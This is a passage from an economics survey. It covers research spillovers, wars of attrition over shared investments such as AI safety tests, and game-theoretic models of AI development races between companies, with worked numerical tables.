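| β = 0.5 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 58.1% | 901 | 1,280 |
| β = 1 | 9.3 | 35.7 | 65.8% | 690 | 1,594 |

Now the firm that started behind can overtake the stronger one. Copying makes it larger, and its own research becomes more profitable because each cost reduction applies to more sales. It therefore does more research as β rises, while the stronger firm does less. A firm would keep its results secret here if it could, although it might accept a large spillover that ran in both directions.

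The weaker firm's overtaking depends on the assumption that each firm's discoveries add in full to the other's, as if the two never found the same thing. This probably overstates how much the weaker firm gains from copying, since much of what the other firm knows should be of no use to it once it is ahead.

In *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures* (2000), Amir and Wooders study two firms that start out identical. Results can flow only from the firm that does more research to the one that does less. When one firm does more research, the other's best response is to do less. In equilibrium, one becomes an innovator and the other an imitator of a different size, so copying need not make firms alike. But since neither firm starts out weaker, the model has no laggard whose share could rise. In *Effects of One‐Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry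 Price, Welfare* (1999), Amir and Wooders show that the gaps in market share and profit depend on the cost of research as well as on the spillover.

*Endogenous Asymmetry and Cooperative R&D in Linear Duopoly with Spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2009) models two firms that can remain unequal only if research is productive enough relative to the benefits of imitation. A larger spillover then narrows the difference between them but lowers their joint profit, so if the smaller firm gains, the larger one loses more.

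Luckraz (2005), in *Essays in Technology Gap and Process Spillovers at the Firm Level*, lets the spillover depend on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard with little technology of its own has much to copy, and one that has nearly caught up has little. If the leader's research is x₁ and the laggard's is x₂, the fraction that reaches the laggard is

β = s(x₁ − x₂)/(1 + sx₁)

where s measures how easily knowledge leaks. Copying also costs money in this model, and the laggard's research is more expensive the further behind it is.

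Luckraz finds that the laggard begins to cut its own research once the leader's research passes a certain level. As s rises from zero, the laggard's free-riding increases and then decreases. Luckraz explains this by diminishing returns to imitation, because a firm that has copied most of what its rival knows must make further progress by itself. The published version, *Dynamic noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with spillovers and technology gap* (2007), also limits the positive relationship to small spillovers. These results concern research effort and do not establish that the laggard's market share or profit follows the same curve.

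They also require that, before any research, a unit costs more to produce than any buyer would pay. The model therefore describes a technology that is not yet ready for sale, and it fits poorly with language models that companies already sell.

### Research that responds to the gap

A model with a single round of research cannot show how a firm might change its plans when it sees its rival catching up. Luckraz also turned the one-way model into a differential game, in which each firm plans its whole schedule of research at the start, taking the other's schedule as given. The laggard catches up completely and the leader reduces its research, but both firms' unit costs eventually settle at the highest price buyers would pay, so their output and profit on sales fall to zero.

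Results are better if knowledge flows both ways. *Long-term research and development incentives in a dynamic Cournot duopoly* (Yap, Luckraz and Tey, 2014) finds that two unequal firms still have a reason to innovate in the long run as long as each benefits from the other's research. However, the leader could have this incentive and do less research than it would in secret. The finding also leaves open whether the laggard's share and profit rise.

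Smrkolj and Wagener (2014), in *Research among Copycats*, allow both firms to adjust their research at every moment to the two current unit costs. Strength here means having the lower of the two. Leaving out random shocks, firm 1's unit cost c₁ changes at the rate

(dc₁/dt)/c₁ = δ − k₁ − βk₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the firms' research efforts and δ is the rate at which costs rise as technology ages. Either firm can also stop producing or give up research.

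Research effort cuts costs by a percentage, so it takes more off a high cost than a low one. In one example, the stronger firm starts with a unit cost of 0.19 and the weaker firm with 0.44, and no buyer would pay more than 1. If β is above 0.19/0.44, or about 0.43, the stronger firm's research lowers its rival's cost by more than its own, which gives it good reason to hold back. At β = 0.5, a stronger firm with very low costs may stop its research for a while and rely on what it can copy from its rival, becoming the free-rider.

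The weaker firm starts this example with about 23 percent of sales. Without random shocks, the two firms' costs converge, so its share approaches 50 percent and its profit before research spending rises. This gain lasts, unlike the temporary one from generic advertising. Costs converge at all three spillovers that Smrkolj and Wagener compare (β = 0, 0.5 and 0.9), so the weaker firm can catch up even without copying. Copying affects how fast it catches up, and more copying can slow it down. At β = 0.9, costs converge more slowly than in the other two cases and remain highest, because the stronger firm does so little research at the beginning. The firms' total profits still rise with the spillover, since they spend less on research.

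With no spillovers, a small cost advantage early in a technology's development can be enough for the stronger firm to drive the weaker one out by investing heavily. With a spillover of β = 0.5, the weaker firm can survive a much larger disadvantage. Raising β to 0.9 helps it further if production costs are still high, but hurts it if the technology is already well developed, because there may be too little new research to copy. In markets with low profit potential, even a small disadvantage can drive the weaker firm out at any stage unless the spillover is large enough, but past some point a larger spillover again favours monopoly.

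These results come from numerical solutions, so the exact turning points depend on the chosen values. But they are a better guide to a long rivalry than Luckraz's fixed schedules, because a leader that notices a competitor catching up will not usually keep to its original plan. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about spillovers. Smrkolj and Wagener describe an earlier game with fixed schedules, by Cellini and Lambertini, in which every increase in the spillover lowers long-run costs. In Smrkolj and Wagener's own game, increasing the spillover lowers costs only up to a point, and costs are highest when spillovers are high.

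### Copying takes research of one's own

Most of these models let a firm use its rival's results even if it has no researchers of its own. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm has to do research itself to benefit from other firms' research. Economists call the ability to use outside research *absorptive capacity*. Because a firm needs this ability to benefit from spillovers, they also make its own research more useful, which is the main reason to doubt that spillovers must discourage research.

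Suppose a firm must do 20 units of research to absorb the full spillover and absorbs proportionately less if it does fewer. Its rival does 20 units and β is 0.5. Each unit of research the firm does, up to 20, then lowers its cost by 1 directly and by another 0.5 by helping it copy its rival. A firm that does no research learns nothing from its rival, so it can't free-ride completely, but it can still do less research than its rival and benefit from the rival's work. Needing research in order to copy gives the weaker firm a reason to invest, but the stronger firm still has to worry about helping a competitor. Luckraz cites later work by Grünfeld in which absorptive capacity does not necessarily increase research.

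Firms also differ in how well they can imitate their rivals. Ceccagnoli (2005), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, models an industry in which innovators do research and can imitate each other well, while other firms do no research and imitate less. When innovators learn more from each other, they take sales from the other firms, and larger sales make further research more profitable. But each innovator's own research also gives it less of an advantage over the other innovators. Ceccagnoli shows that the first effect can be stronger if enough firms do no research, research is cheap enough and demand responds strongly to price.

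His equations give the following results for an industry with two innovators and four other firms. The numbers are the same as in the first example, except that research is more expensive (γ = 3).

| Who can use an innovator's results | Research per innovator | Combined share of the four other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 13.8 | 46% |
| The other innovator, at β = 0.5 | 17.1 | 30% |
| The other innovator at β = 0.5, and the four other firms at β = 0.4 | 6.9 | 60% |

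In the second row, sharing among the innovators increases their research and hurts the four other firms. If those four firms did not exist, the same spillover would reduce research per innovator from 17.4 to 13.3. In the third row, the other firms can copy almost as well as the innovators can. The other firms gain a majority of the market, and the innovators do half as much research as they would if they kept it secret.

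Ceccagnoli tested part of this with a 1994 survey of American industrial laboratories, covering 713 business units. Among units of the same size, those one standard deviation less able to protect their process innovations spent about a fifth to a quarter less on process research. The reduction was smaller where more of a unit's rivals did not innovate, as the model predicts. But in the model, spillovers increase research through the benefit of growing larger, which a comparison of same-size units leaves out. The survey therefore supports the idea that the mix of rivals matters, but does not show that spillovers raise research overall.

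### Papers and open weights

All these models assume that research lowers the cost of each unit sold. A published method for running a language model with less computing power fits this assumption well. So does a method that improves a language model's answers, because in the linear equations a $1 increase in what buyers will pay for a firm's product has the same effect as a $1 cut in its unit cost. But open weights mainly save the one-off expense of training, and in the equations that saving adds to a firm's profit without changing its sales. Open weights do change market shares if they let a company enter the market or sell a better language model than it could have trained.

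The models also treat the spillover β as given, but an AI company can decide what to publish and when, and can use a result for months before describing it. It has less control over knowledge that leaves with departing staff or through distillation. Where firms can choose how much to share, moderate sharing may not last. Luckraz reports that Katsoulacos and Ulph found in 1998 that competing firms would choose either the largest or the smallest possible spillover.

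If rival companies all publish papers, knowledge can flow in both directions, so the two-way example is the better analogy and even the stronger firm may gain. If the leading company releases open weights, the situation is closer to the one-way example, unless the companies that build on the model publish their improvements. The one-way example still exaggerates the threat, because two companies often work on the same improvement, and a company that adopts a rival's model usually replaces its own and cannot simply add the two together.

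Papers and open weights differ most clearly in how much absorptive capacity they require. To use a paper on training methods, a firm needs researchers who understand it and enough computing power to apply it. Running a downloaded model takes far less expertise, though adapting it well still takes some. Papers therefore mostly help firms that do their own research (the second row of the last table), while open weights also help firms that do none (the third row). If the analogy holds, open weights are better than papers for the weakest firms' market share but worse for the leaders' incentive to pay for the next model.

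## Models of waiting for the other firm to pay

In the models so far, both firms usually pay something, and a firm free-rides by spending little. But some shared investments need only one firm to pay. If two AI developers need the same safety test, one of them can build it for both, and each may hold off in the hope that the other will, which delays the test.

Economists call this a *war of attrition*. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines it as a game in which each of two players chooses when to concede if the other has not already. A player gets a lower return by conceding later, but at any moment does better if the other concedes first. With a shared investment, conceding means paying for it. John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study animal conflicts, and economists have since applied it to price wars,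 strikes and public goods. These models, too, apply to AI only by analogy.

### The simplest version

Suppose a safety test costs 10 to build, and each of two developers loses 1 for every month without it. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out discounting. Firm 1 can build the test now for 10, or wait a little longer. Waiting for a short time dt costs it dt, but firm 2 may build the test in that time, which would save firm 1 the 10. If firm 2 gives in at a rate of λ₂ a month, the expected saving is 10λ₂dt. Firm 1 is indifferent between building and waiting when

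10λ₂ = 1, so λ₂ = 0.1

If firm 2 gave in at a rate above 10 percent a month, firm 1 would always wait, and if the rate were lower, firm 1 would build immediately. The same reasoning applies to firm 2, so in the equilibrium with random delay, each firm gives in at a rate of 10 percent a month.

Together the two firms give in at a rate of 20 percent a month, so the test is built after five months on average. Each firm expects to lose 5 by waiting and has an even chance of paying 10 for the test, so its expected cost is 10, the same as if it had built the test at the start. The cost of the delay cancels the expected saving from free-riding, and the firms' joint expected cost is 20, compared with 10 if one of them had built the test on the first day.

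The game also has two equilibria without delay. In each, one firm builds at once because it expects the other never to build. The firm that builds pays 10 and the other pays nothing. Nothing in the game determines which of two identical firms will pay, which is one reason economists have focused so much on the equilibrium with random delay.

That equilibrium looks less plausible when the firms differ. Suppose the large developer loses 2 for each month without the test and the small one loses 1. The small developer must then give in at 20 percent a month to keep the large one indifferent, while the large one still gives in at 10 percent. The small developer therefore builds the test two times out of three, although it has less at stake. This is the opposite of Olson's claim about small and large members of a group, and it happens because each firm's rate depends on the other firm's losses,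 not its own.

### One chance to pay

In practice, the cost of waiting changes unpredictably. *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) studies a game in which payoffs fluctuate at random while the players hold out. If the players also differ even slightly in what they get from conceding, the equilibrium with random delay disappears. The result covers strategies that depend on current conditions and not on the history of the game.

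Kim and Kwon reproduce this result for their common good, whose stock also fluctuates at random. They first assume that only one investment in it is possible. A firm acting alone would pay once the stock fell to a certain threshold, which is lower for a firm with a higher fixed cost. For both firms to delay at random, both must be indifferent between paying and waiting at the same levels of the stock. If their fixed costs differ, only the firm with the lower cost would be willing to pay over some range of the stock. Unless that firm can count on its rival to pay later, it pays as soon as the stock enters this range, and the stand-off never starts.

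Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call the conclusion that no attrition can occur "unwarranted" because it leaves out strategies in which a firm chooses at random whether to leave each time conditions reach one exact point. In their example, two firms would each prefer the other to leave a shrinking market. The firm that would get less for its assets makes this random choice each time conditions fall to the point at which it would leave if it had no hope of outlasting its rival. The other firm, which has more to gain from selling up, holds out until conditions are even worse. So firms that differ can still delay, even when the game is played once. Kim and Kwon exclude such strategies as impractical, and say their own result does not rule out every equilibrium with random delay.

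### Repeated chances to pay

When Kim and Kwon allow any number of investments in the common good, random delay becomes possible between unequal firms.

In their numerical example, each firm's profit flow is the square root of the stock, the discount rate is 1, and the stock declines at an average rate of 0.5. Adding one unit to the stock costs 1, and the lower-cost firm also pays a fixed cost of 0.015 when it invests. Acting alone, this firm would let the stock fall to 0.0439 and then restore it to 0.148, at a total cost of about 0.119.

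In the two-firm equilibrium, the lower-cost firm pays immediately with some probability when the stock falls to 0.0439. If it does not, both firms wait, and each may pay at any moment, with a likelihood that rises as the stock falls further. The higher-cost firm would normally wait for a lower stock, but restoring the stock now is worth more to it because its rival may pay immediately the next time the stock runs down. The equilibrium probability of immediate payment is the one that makes the higher-cost firm willing to pay from 0.0439 downwards, like its rival. If the higher-cost firm's fixed cost is 0.0165, the model gives a probability of about 10 percent.

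Waiting for the other firm to pay can nearly double the time between investments. If the fixed costs are almost equal and the stock follows its typical path, there is about an even chance that neither firm has paid two units of time after the stock reaches 0.0439. By then the stock has fallen to about a third of that level. The earlier decline from 0.148 to 0.0439 takes only about 2.3 units of time on average.

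This equilibrium exists as long as the costlier firm's fixed cost is at most 0.01729. Above that, the costlier firm would do better by making a token payment that lifts the stock just over the threshold, because the cheaper firm would then have another chance to pay for a full restoration.

Kim and Kwon conclude that delay is much more robust to differences between firms than the single-investment game suggests. Their example supports this only weakly. The limit of 0.01729 is 15 percent above the lower-cost firm's fixed cost, but that fixed cost is only an eighth of the total cost of restoring the stock, so a difference of about 2 percent in the total is enough to end this kind of delay.

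They also compare the equilibrium with one in which the cheaper firm always pays as soon as the stock reaches 0.0439, and with the policy that would maximise the firms' joint value. They show the comparison as a graph for a costlier firm with a fixed cost of 0.0165. Their equations give these discounted values when the stock starts at 0.148:

| | Cheaper firm | Costlier firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
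| Both firms may delay | 0.309 | 0.310 | 0.619 |
| The cheaper firm always pays at once | 0.309 | 0.326 | 0.635 |
| Joint optimum | | | 0.787 |

Ending the delay makes the free-rider about 5 percent better off but does not benefit the firm that pays, so the payer has no reason of its own to end the stand-off. Even without the delay, the firms' total payoff stays well below the joint optimum. A joint owner would restore the stock when it fell to 0.267, about six times the level at which the lower-cost firm acts. Ending the delay matters more when the stock is low. Starting from a stock of 0.0439, it raises the total payoff from 0.391 to 0.515, compared with a joint optimum of 0.683.

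### Paying any amount at any time

Fixed costs force a firm to choose between a large payment and none. *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (Kwon, 2019) removes these costs, so either firm can add any amount to the stock at any time for a constant price per unit. A single firm would then contribute just enough to keep the stock from falling below a threshold. In one possible equilibrium, two identical firms start contributing at the same threshold, but they contribute gradually and let the stock fall below it. They contribute faster as the stock gets lower.

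In an example without random shocks, a single firm holds the stock, an index that can be negative, at −4.01, while two firms let it settle at −5.69. By the model's equations, a firm's profit flow before contributions is about −2.3 at the higher level and −4.5 at the lower one.

Here too, a difference between the firms removes the slow equilibrium, at least among equilibria with smooth value functions. One firm eventually holds the stock at its own threshold and the other free-rides. But the firm that pays may be the one with the higher cost. Kwon finds that a firm whose price per unit is 1 can end up as the sole long-run payer as long as its rival's price is at least 0.5383, which is little more than half as much.

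An appendix on research gives a different result. Two firms need the same new technology, and both can use it in full as soon as either develops it. Each chooses a level of research effort, which it can raise but never lower. In the equilibrium Kwon describes, both firms go straight to their final level of effort instead of waiting. He reasons that a firm able to make a modest effort immediately does not need to delay.

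The firms still free-ride, because each makes less effort than would be best for the two together. Suppose the technology is worth 16 to each firm and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. A firm's effort is its yearly rate of success, and an effort of x costs x²/2 a year. If there is no extra cost for raising effort, each firm chooses an effort of 1, and the technology arrives after six months on average. One firm working alone would choose 1.69 and need about seven months, so the second firm saves only about a month. If the firms maximised their joint value, each would choose 1.74, and the technology would take about three and a half months.

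Free-riding is not necessarily worse when firms cannot take back their contributions. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (Ferrari, Riedel and Steg, 2018) models people who divide their wealth between private consumption and irreversible contributions to a public good. Free-riding lowers total contributions, but in the explicitly solved case, where the people are identical, neither uncertainty nor irreversibility changes the degree of free-riding.

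### Subsidising one firm

Since random delay disappears when firms differ enough, Kim and Kwon suggest that governments could speed up investment by making firms differ, for instance by subsidising only one of them. In their example, if both firms had a fixed cost of 0.015, it would be enough to give one of them a subsidy of about 0.0023 per investment, which is about 2 percent of the investment's total cost.

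The same subsidy for both firms would leave them identical, so the delay could continue. Subsidizing only the firm with the higher fixed cost could even bring the delay back. If the fixed costs were 0.015 and 0.018, the firms would be too different for this equilibrium, but reducing the higher cost to 0.016 would make it possible again. A policy of supporting smaller developers could therefore bring back the delay, unless the subsidy were large enough to make the smaller developer's cost clearly the lower of the two.

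A small subsidy may also fail to determine which firm pays. Kwon's figure of 0.5383 suggests that a firm's cost may have to fall to nearly half of its rival's before that firm is sure to pay. If the difference is smaller, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a public announcement that one firm has accepted responsibility may affect the result as much as the subsidy does.

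The most important omission in Kim and Kwon's model is competition for customers. In the earlier example with a large and a small developer, suppose the test also lets the small developer win business worth 1.5 a month from the large one. A month's delay then costs the large developer only 0.5 and the small one 2.5, so the small developer has more reason to build the test. If the small developer could win business worth more than 2 a month, the large one would prefer to have no test, even if a subsidy covered the entire cost of building it.

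### Building a test and maintaining it

Suppose there is no such business stealing, and the test will be obsolete in eight months because new models will pass it easily. It still costs 10 to build. The small developer would save at most 8, so it never builds the test. The large developer can save 16 and knows the small one won't build the test, so it builds immediately. It gains 6 after paying for the test, while the small developer gains 8 without paying anything. The clear difference in what the test is worth to them prevents the delay, but the small developer free-rides completely.

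Maintenance is closer to the models with repeated investment. A test loses value as its questions leak into training data and as people find new ways to misuse AI models, so someone has to keep replacing the old material. The cost or value of this work probably differs by far more than 2 percent between a large and a small developer. If the analogy holds, one of them, most likely the large one, will do all the maintenance, and neither will wait long for the other. Long delays are more likely between developers of similar size. Similarly, in the advertising model of Bass and his co-authors, firms that were alike underspent the most.

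The small developer then gets updates to the test when they suit the large one. If both use the test for the same purposes, this does not hurt the small developer, because the large one has more at stake and will update the test sooner than the small one would. But the large developer has no reason to add material that only the small one needs, such as questions in a language that few of its own customers speak.

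These models also assume that each firm knows the other's costs and benefits. But a small developer may not know whether the large one intends to update a test or abandon it, and it loses little by waiting a few months to find out. The large developer could prevent this delay by announcing its plans, even if it plans to abandon the test.

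## Models of AI races in which the leader's work helps the follower

The models so far come from other industries or from general theory, but economists and political scientists have also modelled AI development itself, usually as a race. These models add a prize for being ahead and a possible disaster that would harm every developer, whoever caused it. Because of the prize, a developer loses more by helping a rival, but the possible disaster gives it a reason to care what its rival does. The stronger developer is the one currently ahead, with the more advanced technology or the established product.

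*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of an AI race in which developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed. The race can become more dangerous when developers know more about their rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) attributes this result to the assumption that finishing slightly ahead wins the whole prize, so a developer that knows what it takes to outdo the others will do it. A 2026 University of Chicago working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors added market structure to this kind of race. Developers in both the 2016 and 2026 models act only once, so a leader cannot release a result and see how its rival responds. Modeling that exchange requires a race that unfolds over time.

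### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

Stafford and Trager wrote their paper, a preliminary draft, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It describes a leader that shares discoveries to persuade a follower to leave the race. The players are two states, although companies may do the research for them.

In each round, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and every accident costs both states λ. The state with more discoveries can then give some of them to the other. The payoffs are:

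- A discovery that both states have earns each of them α/2 a round. A discovery that only the leader has earns the leader α.
- Each advance beyond the leader's current knowledge has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on the winner earns τ a round and the loser pays κ.

Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself and is certain to win. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

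Suppose the leader has six discoveries and the follower has four. The leader earns 4α a round and the follower earns 2α, a third of the total. After ten more discoveries under the deal, the leader earns 9α and the follower earns 7α, which raises the follower's share to 44 percent. Each discovery adds α/2 to each firm's profit per round, and the follower pays nothing for the research. However, the follower is not quite a free-rider, because it gives up its chance of winning in return.

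Whether the two sides keep to the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In Stafford and Trager's main example, α is 0.9, and one state's research causes each state expected accident losses of 0.25 a round. A leader so far ahead that it cannot lose gains an extra 0.45 a round by keeping one discovery to itself. The follower then resumes research, but this adds only 0.25 a round to the leader's expected accident losses, so the leader breaks the deal. By the model's equations, such a leader shares only if α/2 is no larger than those losses.

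The distant follower would accept the deal, which gives it discoveries worth 3.1 at no cost. Its own research would cost it 1.25 a round, including accidents, and yield discoveries with a discounted value of 3.4.

As the gap narrows, the leader stands to lose more from a race and the follower stands to gain more. In the example, the deal works only at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one the follower prefers to race, and at three or more the leader does. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Lowering the loser's cost κ from 4 to 1 makes the deal impossible at any gap, because the leader then has too little to lose. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large gap does not prevent a deal. With the example's other numbers unchanged, a leader far ahead would share if α were between about 0.33 and 0.5. Below 0.33, a distant follower would drop out without a deal.

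The leader could instead pay the follower cash to stay out of the race, but a single payment fails because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail, because the leader's advantage grows while the follower stays out, until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A follower that expects this refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only sharing works and others in which only cash does.

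The deal can survive poor monitoring. If the follower can do research in secret, it may still choose not to when accidents are likely or severe, since an accident would also reveal the research. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one every few rounds. That version of the deal may collapse through bad luck, because the follower can't tell whether the leader has nothing left to share or is withholding discoveries.

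Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case, though it is at best an analogy for AI. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. The record of such help is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, but one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

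Like the leader in Stafford and Trager's theoretical model, an AI company that publishes the weights of an older model but keeps its newest one private shares old discoveries while protecting its lead. But the companies that download the weights promise nothing in return, so the company lacks that leader's reason for sharing. A leader could attach conditions more easily by letting a rival use a model on the leader's own servers, an option that Stafford and Trager mention but do not analyze formally.

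### Openness that helps a later entrant

Companies may share for commercial reasons even when nobody offers restraint in return. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study an established developer that chooses how open to make its model, knowing that a competitor will learn from it. Their analysis includes no disaster, and the two developers compete for one customer, a company that adapts an AI model and builds a product on it.

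In the first period, the incumbent developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. The customer then chooses the quality of its product, Q₁, which also determines how much people use it. Reaching that quality costs the customer cQ₁²/(1 + η), so openness makes the model cheaper to adapt and increases the incumbent's fee income.

A second developer enters in the next period and always charges the low fee. The customer's cost of adapting the entrant's model is divided by 1 + η, because the entrant has learned from the incumbent's openness. The cost of adapting the incumbent's model is divided by 1 + kQ₁, because the customer has gained experience with it. Xu and colleagues call this the data flywheel, and k measures its strength. Both developers are fully open in the second period and, when they compete for the customer, both charge the low fee. The customer therefore stays with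 the incumbent if

kQ₁ ≥ η

An incumbent that shared nothing would always keep the customer, so everything the entrant earns comes from the incumbent's openness. The table uses the paper's strategy names and applies the model's equations to the numbers in one of the paper's examples, where openness can be at most 1.5.

| Flywheel strength (k) | Incumbent's strategy | Openness | First-period fee | Incumbent's total profit | Entrant's profit |
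|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 0.36 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0 |

The incumbent benefits from openness in two different situations. When the flywheel is weak, it does best to open fully, charge the high fee and let the entrant win the second period. Keeping the customer would require restricting openness to 0.14 and would earn the incumbent less, 6.8 in total. When the flywheel is strong, the incumbent can be almost fully open and still keep the customer, because the customer's experience outweighs what the entrant learns. Between these cases, from about k = 0.19 to 0.24, the incumbent restricts openness to keep the entrant out.

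A law requiring full openness would let the entrant win the customer in the second period at every value of k the model covers. Xu and colleagues warn that such a law can reduce total welfare, because an incumbent that expects to lose its customer raises its fee. They call this the openness trap. With the numbers used here, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model's assumptions allow. At k = 0.25, the law would increase total welfare by about 6 percent.

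A merger between the incumbent and the customer shuts out the entrant. If a government subsidises the customer's fees, an incumbent with a moderately weak flywheel may switch from defending its position to harvesting, which lets the entrant in.

Xu and colleagues describe Meta's Llama models as an example of the Dominate strategy and OpenAI's closed models as an example of Defend. The Llama example fits only loosely, because Meta charged most users nothing, and an incumbent in their economic model would earn nothing at a fee of zero. Meta's return would have to come from something the model leaves out. The model also has a single customer, so an entrant gets all of the second-period market or none of it. With many customers, some would probably switch and others would stay.

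### Restraint as a common good

Besides contributing research and model weights, a leader may make its rival safer by slowing down, if faster development raises the risk of a disaster. The firm that slows down gives up profit. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange.

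Two identical firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster could end all profit. Once both have stopped, they keep their technology and the risk disappears.

Each firm's contribution to the library of safety tests counted separately. Here, the firm that goes furthest determines the risk, so one firm's restraint removes no danger until its rival also stops, but it immediately gives the rival a commercial advantage.

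In one of the paper's examples, market share depends on relative technology, and a lead of one year gives a firm 88 percent of the market. The risk of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and rises as technology advances. The model's equations give these results if each firm sees at once when the other stops:

| When the firms stop | Value of the first to stop | Value of the second | Probability of disaster |
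|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| One after 2.75 years, the other after 3.17 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 72% |
| Both after 4.26 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 89% |

Both firms would be best off if both stopped at the start. But if one stopped then, the other would continue for about 1.1 years and take 90 percent of the market. In the middle row, which is an equilibrium, the firm that stops second ends up with 70 percent of the market and is worth over 60 percent more than its rival. The first firm still gains by stopping early, because its rival then has less to win by continuing and stops sooner than it otherwise would. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond the last row's 4.26 years in any equilibrium.

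This depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. In another example, disaster is so likely that both firms should stop at once, but news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm can either stop first or continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The table gives the firm's value in each case, in years of current profit.

| Average delay | Stop first, while the rival continues until it notices | Continue until it is clear that the rival has stopped |
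|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| One month | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Each firm would be worth 10 if both stopped together and 1.2 if neither ever stopped. The firm that waits for proof before stopping does better than the firm that stopped first, but worse than if both had stopped together. Faster news reduces the waiting firm's advantage over the first from 2.2 years of profit to about half a year.

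Faster news can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only an 8 percent chance of being rational, and an irrational rival would never stop. If news takes three years to arrive on average, both firms may still stop at the start, because waiting for proof that the rival is rational is too dangerous. With a one-year delay, waiting is safe enough to tempt them, and in every equilibrium neither firm ever stops. With a three-month delay, a firm can again risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. Fudenberg and Koh describe waiting for proof as free-riding, since the firm relies on its rival's restraint before showing any itself.

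Their results also depend on the assumption that the danger comes only from the most advanced technology. They suggest that if a second firm close to the frontier added to the risk, one firm's exit could make the race safer for the other and encourage it to continue longer.

### Letting the follower catch up

In practice, a company that pauses can start again. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way without government intervention.

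Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety progresses at a fixed speed g < 1. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and is zero if that firm is not ahead. A pause therefore lets safety catch up, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* stopping removes the danger directly. A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's.

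In the cooperative equilibrium, a follower always develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader slows down if its lead is small enough and safety is not too far behind. Once the two are level, they advance together at the speed of safety progress.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts exactly at the safety limit and the follower earns 74 percent as much as the leader. Safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Their equations give the following discounted values, each divided by the firm's own profit flow at the start:

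| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and both then race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and both then keep pace with safety | 0.370 | 0.469 |

The leader's restraint increases the follower's value by 36 percent and its own by 7 percent. The follower's profit also catches up with the leader's and stays level with it, whereas the follower's gain in the Bass duopoly model is temporary. But the leader gains only if the follower slows down after catching up. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing, it does better by racing from the start, which is also an equilibrium.

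The gap between the firms' profits matters here as well. With the same numbers, if the follower's profit were less than about 42 percent of the leader's, slowing down immediately would be worth less to the leader than racing forever. The follower would take too long to catch up, and the leader would lose too much of its advantage.

Cooperation also requires enough risk. If the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the cooperative equilibrium exists when that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing remains an equilibrium up to a risk of (1 − g)α. Above that, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced. Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier by lowering both thresholds, and it also reduces the growth that a cooperating firm must give up.

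### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh start with two equal firms that honor a promise to keep pace with safety, and let each see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm can use the delay to race in secret. The rival races too once it notices, but both firms then advance at the same speed, so the one that kept its promise remains behind permanently.

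How long a delay can get before cooperation breaks down depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a firm's profit rises at a rate of 100 percent a year when it develops at full speed and falls at a rate of 70 percent a year when its rival does. Suppose also that the discount rate is 40 percent and that safety advances at half of full speed.

| Yearly risk while a firm is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which both firms keep pace with safety |
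|---|---|
| Below 15% | They never do |
| 20% | 0.6 years |
| 30% | 1.8 years |
| 50% or more | Any delay |

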